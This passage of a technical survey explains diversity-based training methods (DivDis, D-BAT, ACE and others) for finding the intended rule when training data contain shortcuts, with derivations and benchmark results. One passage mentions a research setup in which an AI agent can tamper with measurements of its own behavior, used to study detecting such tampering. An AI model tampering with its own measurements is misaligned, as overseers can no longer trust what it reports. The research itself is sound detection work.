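The first term is each head's ordinary loss on the labeled batch. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads, estimated on the target batch. The optional third term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare p_i, the share of target images that head i assigns to each class, with p, the shares the developer expects. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are equal.

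The third term rules out constant answers, which the mutual information penalty cannot do. If the developer expects half the target images to show waterbirds, a head that answers "waterbird" every time has a divergence of

1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit

while a background classifier that splits the images evenly has a divergence of zero. Lee and colleagues found that the exact choice of expected shares had little effect.

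The researchers illustrate the process with points on a plane. The training points lie only in the upper left and lower right quadrants, with one class in each, so either coordinate is enough to predict the label. The target points cover all four quadrants. Two heads learned to fit the labels early in training, then diverged into rules based on different features. When the researchers trained 20 heads on the same task, the heads' straight boundaries together covered the range of linear rules that fit the training data.

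DivDis assumes that the target data contain the same kinds of images as the training data, mixed in different proportions, and that these include images on which the rules conflict. It also works best at a mix rate near 50% if the classes are balanced, as the earlier bird example showed.

The objective does not require the heads to make confident predictions on target images. Two heads that give each class a probability of 50% on every target image incur no penalty from the second or third term. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) argue in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that because nothing in DivDis rewards confidence, its heads may learn blends of two concepts instead of separating them.

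### Contradicting an earlier model

*Agree to Disagree* trains complete networks one after another, using a procedure called D-BAT. The first model trains in the ordinary way and probably learns the easiest rule. The developer then freezes it and trains a new model to fit the same labels while contradicting the frozen one on unlabeled target images. An initial attempt to train both models together was unstable.

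For two classes, the penalty on one target image is

A = −ln( p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the frozen model and the new model give to class 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that two answers differ if each is drawn at random from its model's probabilities. Suppose both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9. That chance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the penalty is −ln 0.18, or about 1.71. If the new model instead gives class 1 a probability of 0.1, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.20. An undecided new model, at 0.5, has a penalty of about 0.69.

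With more than two classes, the method groups together all classes except the one that one of the two models ranks highest, then applies the penalty to that class and the group. This lowers the probability of the shared answer but does not specify which other answer should replace it.

The reason for contradiction comes from a worst-case argument. The developer cannot measure the frozen model's error on target data, because the target data have no labels. But if the intended rule fits the training data, it is one of the rules that the search for a contradicting model could return. Therefore

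target error of f₁ ≤ the largest disagreement on target data between f₁ and any rule that fits the training data

Training a new model to disagree with the frozen model as much as possible gives an estimate of the right-hand side. If even the best attempt produces little disagreement, the frozen model's target error is probably small. But the estimate can be too low, because training may fail to find the rule that disagrees most.

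The paper also proves, for a simplified case, that the new model uses the feature the frozen model ignores. Two yes-or-no features, such as color and shape, match the label on every training example, and the frozen model uses only color. The target data are spread evenly over the combinations that never occur in training. The model that minimizes the D-BAT objective then uses only shape. The proof requires target data in which the two features predict different labels, but those data don't have to come from the exact conditions in which the model will be used. In one experiment with colored digits, for example, the researchers trained on the digits 0 to 4 and used the digits 5 to 9 in random colors as the images to disagree on. In a cancer detection task, they used unlabeled slides from a hospital that appeared in neither the training nor the test data.

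Real target data usually also contain ordinary images, such as waterbirds on water, and there the two parts of the objective conflict. Take an image that occurs once in the training data and once in the target data, and suppose the frozen model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. If the penalty has weight α, the new model's total loss on the two copies is

−ln p₂ − α × ln(0.9 − 0.8 × p₂)

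This is lowest at p₂ = 0.9 / (0.8 × (1 + α)), as long as that value is below 1. With α at 0.2, the new model gives the correct class a probability of about 94%. With α at 1, the probability drops to 56%, so the model barely fits an image whose label it was given. The developer has to choose an α large enough to produce a new rule but small enough to leave predictions on familiar images largely unchanged.

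A network can also escape this conflict by learning to tell the two datasets apart. If all the target images come from a different camera, the new model can use the background on images from the old camera and reverse its answers on images from the new one. It then satisfies both parts of the objective without learning anything about birds. The paper acknowledges that when telling the datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature, the choice of target data adds another shortcut.

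The penalty is also weak where the frozen model is unsure. If p₁ is 0.5, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.5 whatever the new model answers, so the penalty does not influence that answer. This can happen when two features are about equally easy to learn. In the linear example above, a frozen model with weights (0.5, 0.5) uses bird and background equally. It gives a waterbird on land a score of zero, which means p₁ is 0.5, so the penalty has no effect on the images that could separate the two rules. Daniels and colleagues report that D-BAT does poorly on datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other.

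Adding more models creates another problem in two-class tasks. Suppose two existing models give an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same class. A new model trained to differ from both can't choose a third class. Its total penalty is lowest at 0.5, because moving toward either model increases one penalty by more than it reduces the other. The objective therefore favors uncertain predictions on images where the existing models already disagree.

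Other fields have adopted the sequential approach. *Moose* (2026) describes its use in BEARS, a method for systems in which a network recognizes concepts and fixed logical rules derive the final answer from them. Such a system can get the right answer from wrongly recognized concepts. BEARS trains several recognition networks in turn. One training term separates each new network from the average of the ensemble so far, and another keeps the new network's outputs from collapsing onto a single possibility. In use, the system averages the networks' outputs, so its confidence reflects several possible explanations instead of one.

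### Disagreeing only where heads already differ

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the method of Daniels and colleagues, avoids much of the conflict on ordinary images by applying its penalty to only some of the target data. Heads with different random starting weights already differ slightly, and ACE strengthens those differences on the images where they are largest.

With two heads and two classes, there are two ways to disagree. Head 1 may answer "waterbird" while head 2 answers "landbird", or the reverse. The method works as follows:

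1. For every target image in a batch, it multiplies the heads' probabilities to get the chance of each kind of disagreement.
2. For each kind, it selects the k images with the highest chance.
3. It treats the disagreeing answers as if they were correct labels for those images, and trains each head toward its own label with the ordinary classification loss.
4. It leaves the remaining target images out of the penalty, and repeats the selection on the next batch.

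The number k comes from an assumed lower bound on the mix rate. In the image experiments, each batch held 64 target images. With a bound of 50%, split equally between the two kinds of disagreement, ACE selects 16 images for each kind, compared with three for a bound of 10%. The bound starts at zero and rises steadily during training, so the heads begin with the clearest cases.

The table compares the two penalties for a pair of models that have only begun to disagree. The last column shows the probability that head 1 answers "waterbird" multiplied by the probability that head 2 answers "landbird".

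| Target image | Head 1, "waterbird" | Head 2, "waterbird" | D-BAT penalty | Chance of this disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.97 | 0.095 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The D-BAT penalty is about three times as large for the waterbird on water, where both heads are right and should keep agreeing, as for the waterbird on land. ACE ranks the waterbird on land higher, selects it if it can select only one image, and trains head 1 toward "waterbird" and head 2 toward "landbird".

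Training toward fixed labels also rewards confidence. The loss on a selected image keeps falling as the heads' predictions move away from 50%, which pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few images. Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie in these regions. They also report that fixed labels let them train the heads together without the instability of D-BAT.

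The method needs unlabeled target data and assumes that the bound does not exceed the true mix rate. If only 10% of the images in a batch contain a real conflict and the bound is 50%, both rules agree on most of the selected images, and the heads learn to contradict each other there for no reason. The researchers suggest setting the bound by training with several values and keeping the highest that does not cause a large rise in the loss on held-out data. They admit that their threshold for "large" is ad hoc, and they chose it using knowledge of the true mix rate.

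Developers can also use what they know about the task to choose which disagreements to train for. In a version of the Waterbirds benchmark with a complete correlation, one kind of disagreement makes up 40% of the target images and the other only 10%. For such uneven cases, the researchers selected the most likely disagreements of either kind instead of an equal share of each. In another experiment, an AI agent could tamper with the measurements of its own behavior, but never did so when the real outcome was good. The only possible disagreement was therefore a good measurement with a bad outcome, and the researchers removed the other kind from the loss.

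With two classes, F heads can disagree in 2^F − 2 ways, so two heads have 2 kinds of disagreement and six have 62. If a developer splits a 50% bound equally among 62 kinds, each kind gets less than one image in a batch of 64. All the published experiments use two heads. Daniels and colleagues also warn that heads can disagree based on unrelated features, as long as those features do not reduce their accuracy on the training data.

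### Replacing the target data

Suitable target data are often hard to get. Developers may not know the conditions of use in advance, or may have no images in which the features of interest indicate different labels. Several methods therefore train models to disagree on images taken or generated from the training set.

Rubinstein and colleagues use hard training images. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification, applies the multi-class D-BAT penalty to the training images and multiplies it by a separate weight for each one:

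weight of image n = (ensemble's loss on image n) / (average loss in the batch)²

The numerator directs the penalty toward images that the ensemble gets wrong or finds uncertain. The denominator keeps the penalty small early in training, when almost every image is hard. For example, an image with twice the average loss has a weight of 4 / 2² = 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 1 / 0.5² = 4 once the average has fallen to 0.5. The algorithm treats these weights as constants when it updates the models, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by changing these weights instead of the models' answers.

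To use the method on ImageNet, the researchers freeze most of a pretrained network and train only the last two layers of each model. For each batch, they apply the penalty to one random pair of models instead of comparing every pair. Training on random subsets of models sometimes produced diversity even without a penalty.

The method assumes that hard images reveal alternative rules. This is plausible for ambiguous pictures. One of the images that divided the ensemble most was labeled "cowboy hat" but drawn in the style of a comic book, and "comic book" is another ImageNet class. A model that relies on the object and one that relies on the style can give different answers that are both defensible. Under a complete correlation, however, the shortcut fits every training image, so the hard images can't be ones that break it. If all the losses are about equally small, the weights are about equal,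 and the penalty applies to ordinary images that the models already label correctly. The members can then disagree only by making mistakes. The ensemble described earlier is an extreme case, with five distinct answers per photograph and 1% accuracy.

DiffDiv generates the missing images instead. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained a diffusion model on the same images as the classifiers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then produce new images from pure noise. In one of their datasets, each color always occurs with one shape, one size and one orientation. The diffusion model still produced some objects with new combinations of these features. The researchers then trained ensembles of 100 classifiers on the original images, with a diversity penalty on 3,000 generated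 ones.

A diffusion model trained only briefly produces many unusual images, but they do not resemble the real ones. One trained too long reproduces the training data, including its correlations. The useful images come from an intermediate period, which the researchers placed at about 100 passes through the data for the drawn shapes and 800 for one set of face photographs. For the drawn shapes, they counted new combinations using a classifier trained on every combination. A developer whose data contain a complete correlation could not build such a classifier.

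DiffDiv therefore needs no data beyond the training set, but it assumes that the generator separates features that always appear together in the training data. Without a penalty, all 100 models relied mainly on the shortcut. With generated images and the most effective penalty, 11% of the models switched to another feature on the drawn shapes and 23% on the face photographs. When real images with uncorrelated features replaced the generated ones, these shares rose to 16% and 38%.

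The choice of penalty also affects what the models learn from the same generated images. In the earlier paper by Scimeca and colleagues, a mutual information penalty left 94% of the models on the color shortcut and moved the rest to size, the next easiest feature, with an average accuracy of 90% on images like the training data. A penalty that encourages a large KL divergence between the models' outputs left 75% on color and spread the others over three features, but average accuracy fell to 62%. Some models that left the shortcut may therefore have learned no useful rule.

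A simpler substitute is to damage the training images. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) attach five heads to a frozen network that classifies satellite images. The heads have different weights but receive the same features and labels, so ordinary training can give them nearly the same answers ("diversity collapse"). The researchers train the heads to classify clean images correctly and to differ on blurred copies. They chose blur because five separately trained networks were already uncertain about blurred images. The entropy of those networks' combined prediction, a measure of uncertainty, averaged 0.08 on clean images and about 0.75 under strong blur.

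This method is designed to detect unfamiliar images and is less suited to exposing shortcuts. Blur removes fine texture but keeps the main colors and layout, so a blurred image of a waterbird on water still shows the water. Heads can disagree about such an image without any of them learning to separate the bird from its background.

### Varying the network instead of the images

Other recent methods act on the network's weights. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* proposes to retrain a network while blocking what earlier rounds used. After each round, the procedure finds the three input directions to which each layer responds most strongly, using a matrix factorization called singular value decomposition. It stores these directions in a matrix V, resets the network and trains it again on the same data. At every step, it replaces each layer's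 weights W with

W(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The product of these new weights and any stored direction is zero, so the layer can no longer respond to that direction. This is a stronger constraint than merely moving the weights of two models apart, which can leave the function unchanged. In the input layer, it removes patterns that the earlier network relied on. In deeper layers the effect is less clear, because the same direction can represent something else after a reset.

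The method uses no target data and assumes that the strongest directions carry the shortcut. This assumption held on images that join MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, where a small network began to use the photographs in later rounds while its training error stayed near zero. On larger image networks, ensembles built with the method did no better than ensembles with different random seeds, but a penalty on similar internal representations did improve on random seeds.

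*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) produces many predictors from one finished network without retraining it. For each predictor, the method adds random changes to a hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer by least squares so that the outputs on a set of calibration data stay almost the same. The predictors therefore agree on the calibration data but can differ elsewhere. The method needs only the network and the calibration data, but all the predictors inherit the features computed by the layers before the change.

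Developers can also add diversity after deployment. In test-time adaptation, a deployed model adjusts some of its weights on unlabeled inputs, usually by making its own predictions more confident. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this goal is underspecified. Five runs that differed only in their random seed reached almost the same average uncertainty, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The proposed method therefore adapts several copies of the model's normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals, and averages the resulting predictions. Of the penalties tested on similar outputs, similar weights and aligned input gradients, the gradient penalty made adaptation most stable. All the copies start from the same trained model and share its other layers, so the method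 also depends on what the original training preserved.

Most of the evidence that these objectives produce new rules comes from image classification. The thesis also tested diversity objectives on language models. Some penalized similar representations or similar outputs, and others gave certain words more weight. None of the resulting ensembles predicted unfamiliar text significantly better than ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds.

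## Whether the intended rule is among the candidates

If a population lacks the intended rule, no later step can fix this, because a developer can only choose among the candidates that training produced. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied when populations trained with DivDis and D-BAT contain the intended rule. They judged each population by the member that performed best on labeled test data. This *oracle selection* requires labels that a real user would not have, but it is a fair way to find out whether a good candidate exists.

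### How the mix rate changes what training finds

Benoit and colleagues' simplest example uses the plane described earlier, with training points only in the upper left and lower right quadrants. The intended rule assigns a point to class 1 if it lies right of the vertical axis, and the shortcut does so if it lies below the horizontal axis. The two rules agree on every training point and conflict throughout the other two quadrants. Each candidate is a straight boundary through the center, and the first model has already learned the shortcut. They worked out which boundary the second model learns under D-BAT's penalty and under a version of DivDis that also trains its models one after another.

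| Target data | Second model with D-BAT | Second model with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting quadrants only (mix rate 100%) | Intended rule | Diagonal boundary, right on half the target points |
| All four quadrants equally (mix rate 50%) | Inverse of the shortcut, right on half the target points | Intended rule |

Simple arithmetic explains the failures. Let m be the mix rate. The intended rule agrees with the shortcut on a share 1 − m of the target points. With balanced classes, DivDis requires agreement on half of them, whatever m is. If m is 75%, the intended rule agrees with the shortcut on only 25% of the points, so the second model has to agree on another 25%, and it is wrong on all of those. D-BAT requires agreement on none. At the same mix rate, its second model has to contradict the shortcut on the 25% of points where the shortcut is right. If training enforces the penalty fully,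 the second model's error on target data is therefore at least

- |m − ½| with DivDis
- 1 − m with D-BAT

The proof for D-BAT assumes models that give every answer a probability of 0 or 1. A single point of agreement then incurs an infinite penalty, so the second model inverts the shortcut even though this mislabels the training data. In experiments with ordinary probabilities and a limited number of points, the boundary instead turned gradually from one solution to the other as the mix rate changed. The same pattern appeared when a small neural network replaced the straight boundary.

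The researchers then trained small convolutional networks on the joined images described earlier, which pair zeros with cars and ones with trucks. They varied how often the target images broke this pairing and tested the networks on images in which digit and vehicle were unrelated. D-BAT again did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods fell to chance, because the target images contained nothing to separate the two rules. Neither training more models nor choosing the best penalty weight for each mix rate made up for the loss.

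The effect can be much smaller. On face photographs in which hair color was the intended feature and gender the shortcut, D-BAT's accuracy was 84.6% at a mix rate of 100% and 82.8% at 50%. Sequential DivDis reached 84.8% and 86.1% at the same two rates. Each method still did better at the mix rate that suits it, but by less than two points.

### A loss that tolerates a range of mix rates

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE partly in response to this sensitivity. They call a loss *proper* if the correct set of rules receives the lowest possible loss. Here, the correct set is a pair of heads, one following the intended rule and the other following the shortcut. D-BAT's loss is proper only at a mix rate of 100%. The DivDis loss is proper only when the two rules are statistically independent on the target data. If the rules assign shares a and b of the target images to the same class, this happens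 at a mix rate of

a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × b

With balanced classes, that is 50%. But in one version of the face data, the shares were 92% and 20%, so the formula gives 75%. So a developer needs to know the class balance as well as the mix rate to judge whether DivDis suits the data.

ACE applies its penalty only where the heads are already most likely to disagree. Its loss is proper as long as the assumed lower bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true rate. In that case, the algorithm selects no more images than there are conflicts, and the correct pair of heads ranks the truly conflicting images first, so it incurs no loss. If the bound is too high, the loss penalizes even the correct pair.

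The bound is still a guess, and a low guess is safe but does little to rule out two heads that both learn the shortcut. Daniels and colleagues point out that even training without a penalty is proper, since the correct pair fits the training data perfectly. But two copies of the shortcut fit it just as well, and a bound near zero is close to having no penalty. If the bound is 10% and the true mix rate is 50%, the heads need to disagree on only a fifth of the conflicting images. In tests on six datasets, ACE with a bound of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% and above but poorly below that, while a bound of 10% did best when the mix rate was 10%. The search for a bound described earlier gave a strong signal on synthetic images and a moderate one on photographs.

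### Diverse candidates that are all wrong

Even with a well-chosen loss, a large network can, in principle, combine the correct answers on the training data with any answers on the target data. With two classes, there are 2ⁿ ways to label n target images, or about 10³⁰ for 100 images. Benoit and colleagues prove that there can be as many as 2n − 1 candidates of which any two agree on at most half the target images and none is right on more than half.

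The case of n = 4 is small enough to check by hand. Let the intended labels be 1111, and take these seven candidates:

0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001, 0110

Any two of them agree on at most two of the four images. For example, 1010 and 1100 agree on the first and last, while 1010 and 0101 agree on none. The population is very diverse by the standard of pairwise disagreement, but 0000 gets every image wrong and each of the other six gets two right, no better than chance. The only labeling that could join the seven without agreeing with one of them on more than two images is 1111, so diversity alone guarantees that the intended rule is included only when the population has eight candidates.

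The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2n strings of zeros and ones, each of length n, in which any two strings differ in at least half their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string keeps these differences, so one string can always be made equal to the intended labels. The other 2n − 1 strings are the useless candidates. The construction works when n is a power of two, though not for every n. With 1,024 target images, 2,047 diverse candidates could all do no better than chance. The paper gives a similar result for some tasks with more classes. For example, with three classes and nine images, there can be 26 diverse candidates, none of which labels more than a third of the images correctly.

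This is a worst case, and real training does not choose labelings at random. In practice, two candidates are often enough to find the intended rule. Diversity alone cannot explain this, so the learner's bias toward some rules over others must be part of the reason.

### What the architecture and pretraining contribute

Benoit and colleagues measured this bias with an *agreement score*. They labeled images by a rule, trained two networks on those labels from different starting weights, and counted how often the networks agreed on new images. A high score means the architecture learns the rule consistently. On a two-class task built from CIFAR-10 photographs, the intended rule scored 0.83, and a labeling that was random on the target images scored 0.63. The candidates found by D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they followed coherent rules. But their test accuracy was only 60% and 57%,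 where chance is 50%. The architecture's bias had ruled out arbitrary labelings like those in the counting argument, but it had not led to the intended rule.

Pretraining, which starts a network from weights learned on another dataset, greatly improved worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 25.3% with D-BAT and 28.9% with DivDis. Starting from ImageNet weights raised these figures to 59.1% and 81.3%, while the agreement scores barely changed.

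The choice of pretrained network also mattered, as the next table shows for two benchmarks. Waterbirds-CC is the version of Waterbirds with a complete correlation, and is scored by worst-group accuracy. Office-Home has 65 categories of everyday objects. Its models are trained on product pictures and clip art, tested on real-world photographs, and scored by average accuracy. MoCo-v2 and MAE are pretraining methods that do not use labels, and ViT is a vision transformer.

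| Network (accuracy in %) | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
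| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

Choosing the second-best network instead of the best lowers the score by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and the benchmark. A different network is best on each benchmark, and neither is the ViT with MAE, which has the highest accuracy on ImageNet itself.

The table also compares training with and without the penalty. On Office-Home, D-BAT improves the strongest network by about three points, but DivDis makes it worse. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT more than doubles the accuracy of the ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet labels. The penalty seems to help most when the correlation is complete and the pretrained network already represents the neglected feature.

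A larger population did not compensate for a worse network. With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second model reached 57.1%, but its third, fourth and fifth models reached only about 45%. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52% with two to five heads and got worse with more heads, up to 64. The researchers' preliminary explanation is that training fails to minimize the penalty properly when it is averaged over so many pairs of heads, so the decline may reflect a fixable optimization problem. They did not test D-BAT with that many models because it would have taken too much computation.

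They also showed that the best architecture can depend on the target data. They compared a ResNet-18 with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without convolutions. For each architecture, they used a shortcut that it preferred to the intended rule. They then trained D-BAT with two different sets of target images but the same training images, on which the intended rule and both shortcuts agreed.

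| Target data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule contradicts the MLP's shortcut always and the ResNet's half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Intended rule contradicts the ResNet's shortcut always and the MLP's half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT succeeds when the intended rule and the shortcut its first model learned disagree on every target example. The mix rate that matters therefore depends on both the data and which shortcut the network learns. The researchers selected and refined these shortcuts to produce the reversal, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reversals happen with natural data. It does show that a good result on one dataset is a weak reason to use the same network on another.

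Benoit and colleagues suggest giving the members of a population different architectures and pretraining, or choosing the network automatically. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) offers some support for automatic choice, though it selects training algorithms rather than networks. It trains a model to predict which algorithm will suit a dataset, given a description that includes the dataset's size and the degree of shift. On new datasets, the model's choices led to significantly lower error than any fixed algorithm. But a developer who doesn't know that a shortcut exists may be unable to supply an accurate description.

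### Disagreement based on irrelevant features

Candidates can also satisfy the penalty by using features that have nothing to do with the task. *Agree to Disagree* warns about one example, a model that recognizes the target images and reverses the shortcut's answers on them. In a two-class task, this model's accuracy on target data equals the mix rate, so at a mix rate of 10% it is wrong on nine images out of ten.

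Larger networks find such escapes more easily. The paper gives this as one reason they needed smaller penalty weights, and the other is that some target data closely resembled the training data. The weights had to range from 1 down to 0.000001.

The choice of target images also affects how useful the disagreement is. In the digit-and-vehicle task, D-BAT reached 73.3% accuracy when the target images contained cars and trucks. When they contained other categories, such as frogs and cats, it reached 58.0%, compared with 50% for ordinary training, possibly because models can disagree about frogs and cats without learning to tell a car from a truck. When the task used clothing instead of vehicles, the drop was smaller, from 94.8% to 89.0%.

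The researchers also tried to do without a separate target dataset by altering training points until two models disagreed. This worked for points on a plane but not for deep networks on images. Tiny changes to an image can flip a deep network's answer, so altering images can easily create disagreement that does not depend on any meaningful feature.

Daniels and colleagues describe a related risk in their measurement tampering experiment. The target examples were generally harder than the training examples, which could lead the heads to disagree even where the measurement matched the real outcome. They suggest training the network to represent the two datasets more similarly, which would make them harder to tell apart. But too much of this training might also erase the feature that separates the rules, since the conflicts occur only in the target data.

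### What stronger pretraining changes

Better pretraining can make a diverse population more likely to contain the intended rule, as the Waterbirds results show. It can also make the population unnecessary if ordinary training then finds the intended rule.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives an example of the second effect. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch to separate dogs from cats, on data that also contained a shortcut, relied on the shortcut. When pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, the network relied more on the animals. By contrast, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that the shortcut inevitably dominates in its simplified setting when the correlation is as strong as possible. A pretrained network can already have learned the intended feature, which may be enough to change the outcome.

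It is not always enough. ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, yet the pretrained ResNet-50 in the table above reached only 30.1% on Waterbirds-CC with ordinary training. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why a good set of features may not prevent this. They study linear classifiers trained on the features of a finished network. Such training looks for small weights that still separate the classes. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to affect the score, so the classifier prefers it. In their analysis, the cost of relying on a direction in the feature space is

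v² / λ

where v is how much the classifier relies on it and λ is its variance. If the background varies 25 times as much as the bird's shape, relying on it costs one twenty-fifth as much.

*Whitening* removes this preference by rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It needs no information about the shortcut, and it made classifiers more robust on standard benchmarks. But it would not replace a diverse population under a complete correlation. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that a whitened classifier learns in a synthetic task with one intended feature, one spurious feature and many noisy ones. When the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and both features have little noise, their formulas give weights of about 0.97 for the intended feature and 0.02 for the spurious one, after adjusting for scale. As the match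 approaches 100%, the two weights become equal, so the classifier blends the two rules and has no clear answer where they conflict. Whitening makes it easier to learn from examples that break the shortcut, so the training data must contain some.

Large models trained on varied data have also learned shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 spurious patterns from real tasks. Even the strongest models of mid-2025 often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but lowered overall performance.

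Pretraining also doesn't fully determine how a model adapts to new data. Shamsi and colleagues found that the accuracy of their adapted models varied widely with the random seed. When images arrived one at a time, adapting several copies of a pretrained vision transformer without any diversity penalty raised average accuracy by 2.23 points over their best single-model baseline. With penalties and other sources of variety, accuracy improved by between one and four points across the settings they tested.

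A large pretrained model may by itself supply enough variety for some tasks. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attached 100 heads to a language model with two billion parameters to predict which of two responses people prefer. They added a fixed random network to each head's output to make the heads differ, and used no diversity penalty. The heads increased the model's size by 0.03%. A few labeled examples from a user or task then determined how much weight each head received.

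This reweighting helped on many preference tasks, but it cannot recover a rule that no combination of the heads expresses. When the goal was to pick the more harmless response, the equally weighted heads were right 50.9% of the time and the reweighted heads 57.7%. A model fine-tuned for harmlessness reached 73.3%. The small number of examples used for reweighting may explain part of that gap, but the heads probably did not contain the full rule. The method was also weaker when the inputs themselves changed severely, and hidden shortcuts often first cause errors under such changes.

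## Telling the intended candidate from the shortcut

Suppose training has produced a bird classifier and a background classifier, and the developer doesn't know which is which. If bird and background are completely correlated in the training images, the two classifiers get the same score on those images and on held-out images from the same source.

Real candidates are imperfect, so they rarely tie exactly, and a small difference in accuracy can favor the shortcut. In the collage experiment, models could reach much higher accuracy from the digits alone than from the CIFAR-10 photographs alone. If the photographs are the intended feature, a developer who keeps the candidate with the highest held-out accuracy will probably keep the shortcut.

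Training data are more useful for deciding how to train the population. When Lee and colleagues varied the weights of the two DivDis penalties on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, settings that gave high accuracy on held-out source images also tended to give high worst-group accuracy on target images. A developer can therefore set the weights without target labels, but still has to choose among the heads.

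Telling the intended candidate from the shortcut requires information that the training labels lack. A person can label some target examples or look at what each candidate responds to, or the developer may know something about the task that reveals the shortcut. Without this information, the developer can leave the choice open and act cautiously where the candidates disagree.

### Labels for the disputed examples

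DivDis asks a person about the target images that divide the heads most. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each target image, add up the differences between the predictions of every pair of heads.
2. Rank the images by this total and take the m highest.
3. Ask a person to label those m images.
4. Measure each head's accuracy on them and keep the most accurate head.

If the bird classifier gives a waterbird on land a 95% probability of being a waterbird and the background classifier gives it 5%, the image ranks near the top. A waterbird on water, which both classifiers label confidently and correctly, ranks near the bottom. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, but one label was enough to choose between two classifiers on the joined images of digits and vehicles.

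A developer can also label target images at random. This has the advantage that people can do the labeling before training starts, but many of the labels will be for undisputed images. The chance that n random images include no disputed one is

(1 − mix rate)ⁿ

Random labeling needs 29 labels at a mix rate of 10%, but only five at 50%, to have a 95% chance of including at least one disputed image. It worked on the digits and vehicles with a budget of 32 labels at a mix rate of 50%. The extra labels probably helped because the trained heads only approximated the two rules, so a single disputed image could favor the wrong head.

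Lee and colleagues also derive a number of random labels that is enough to find the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in target error between the best head and the second best. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head also has the lowest measured error. The chance that a given head strays further is at most 2 × exp(−mΔ²/2), so the chance that at least one of the N heads does is at most 2N × exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula.

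For two heads, a gap of 50 points and a 5% risk of error, the bound is 36 labels. Using 20 heads raises it only to 54, but keeping two heads and narrowing the gap to 10 points raises it to 877. The number of candidates therefore matters much less than the gap between the best two. If one head follows the intended rule exactly and the other follows the shortcut, the gap Δ equals the mix rate, so random labeling requires many labels when conflicts are rare.

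The proof does not cover the usual DivDis procedure, which labels the most disputed images rather than a random sample. Suppose head A is wrong on 5 of 100 target images and head B is wrong on 20 others, so they disagree on 25. If the five images that A gets wrong are the most disputed, a developer who labels only those five will choose B, although A is more accurate. Labeling a larger share of the disputed images reduces this risk.

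Choosing between finished candidates takes far fewer labels than teaching a network a new rule. On the versions of Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs where the shortcut and the label were completely correlated, DivDis with four target labels did better than either adding 128 labeled target images to the ordinary training set or retraining the last layer on them. But labels help only if the candidates differ. Applying the same selection procedure to two ordinarily trained networks raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 34.8% to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%.

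*REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple questions. For small trees, an algorithm can list every tree that scores close to the best. The method gives more weight to trees that fit the data better, requests a label for the example on which the weighted vote is most evenly split, and then lists the near-optimal trees again. Each request therefore depends on the labels already received, whereas DivDis requests all its labels at once.

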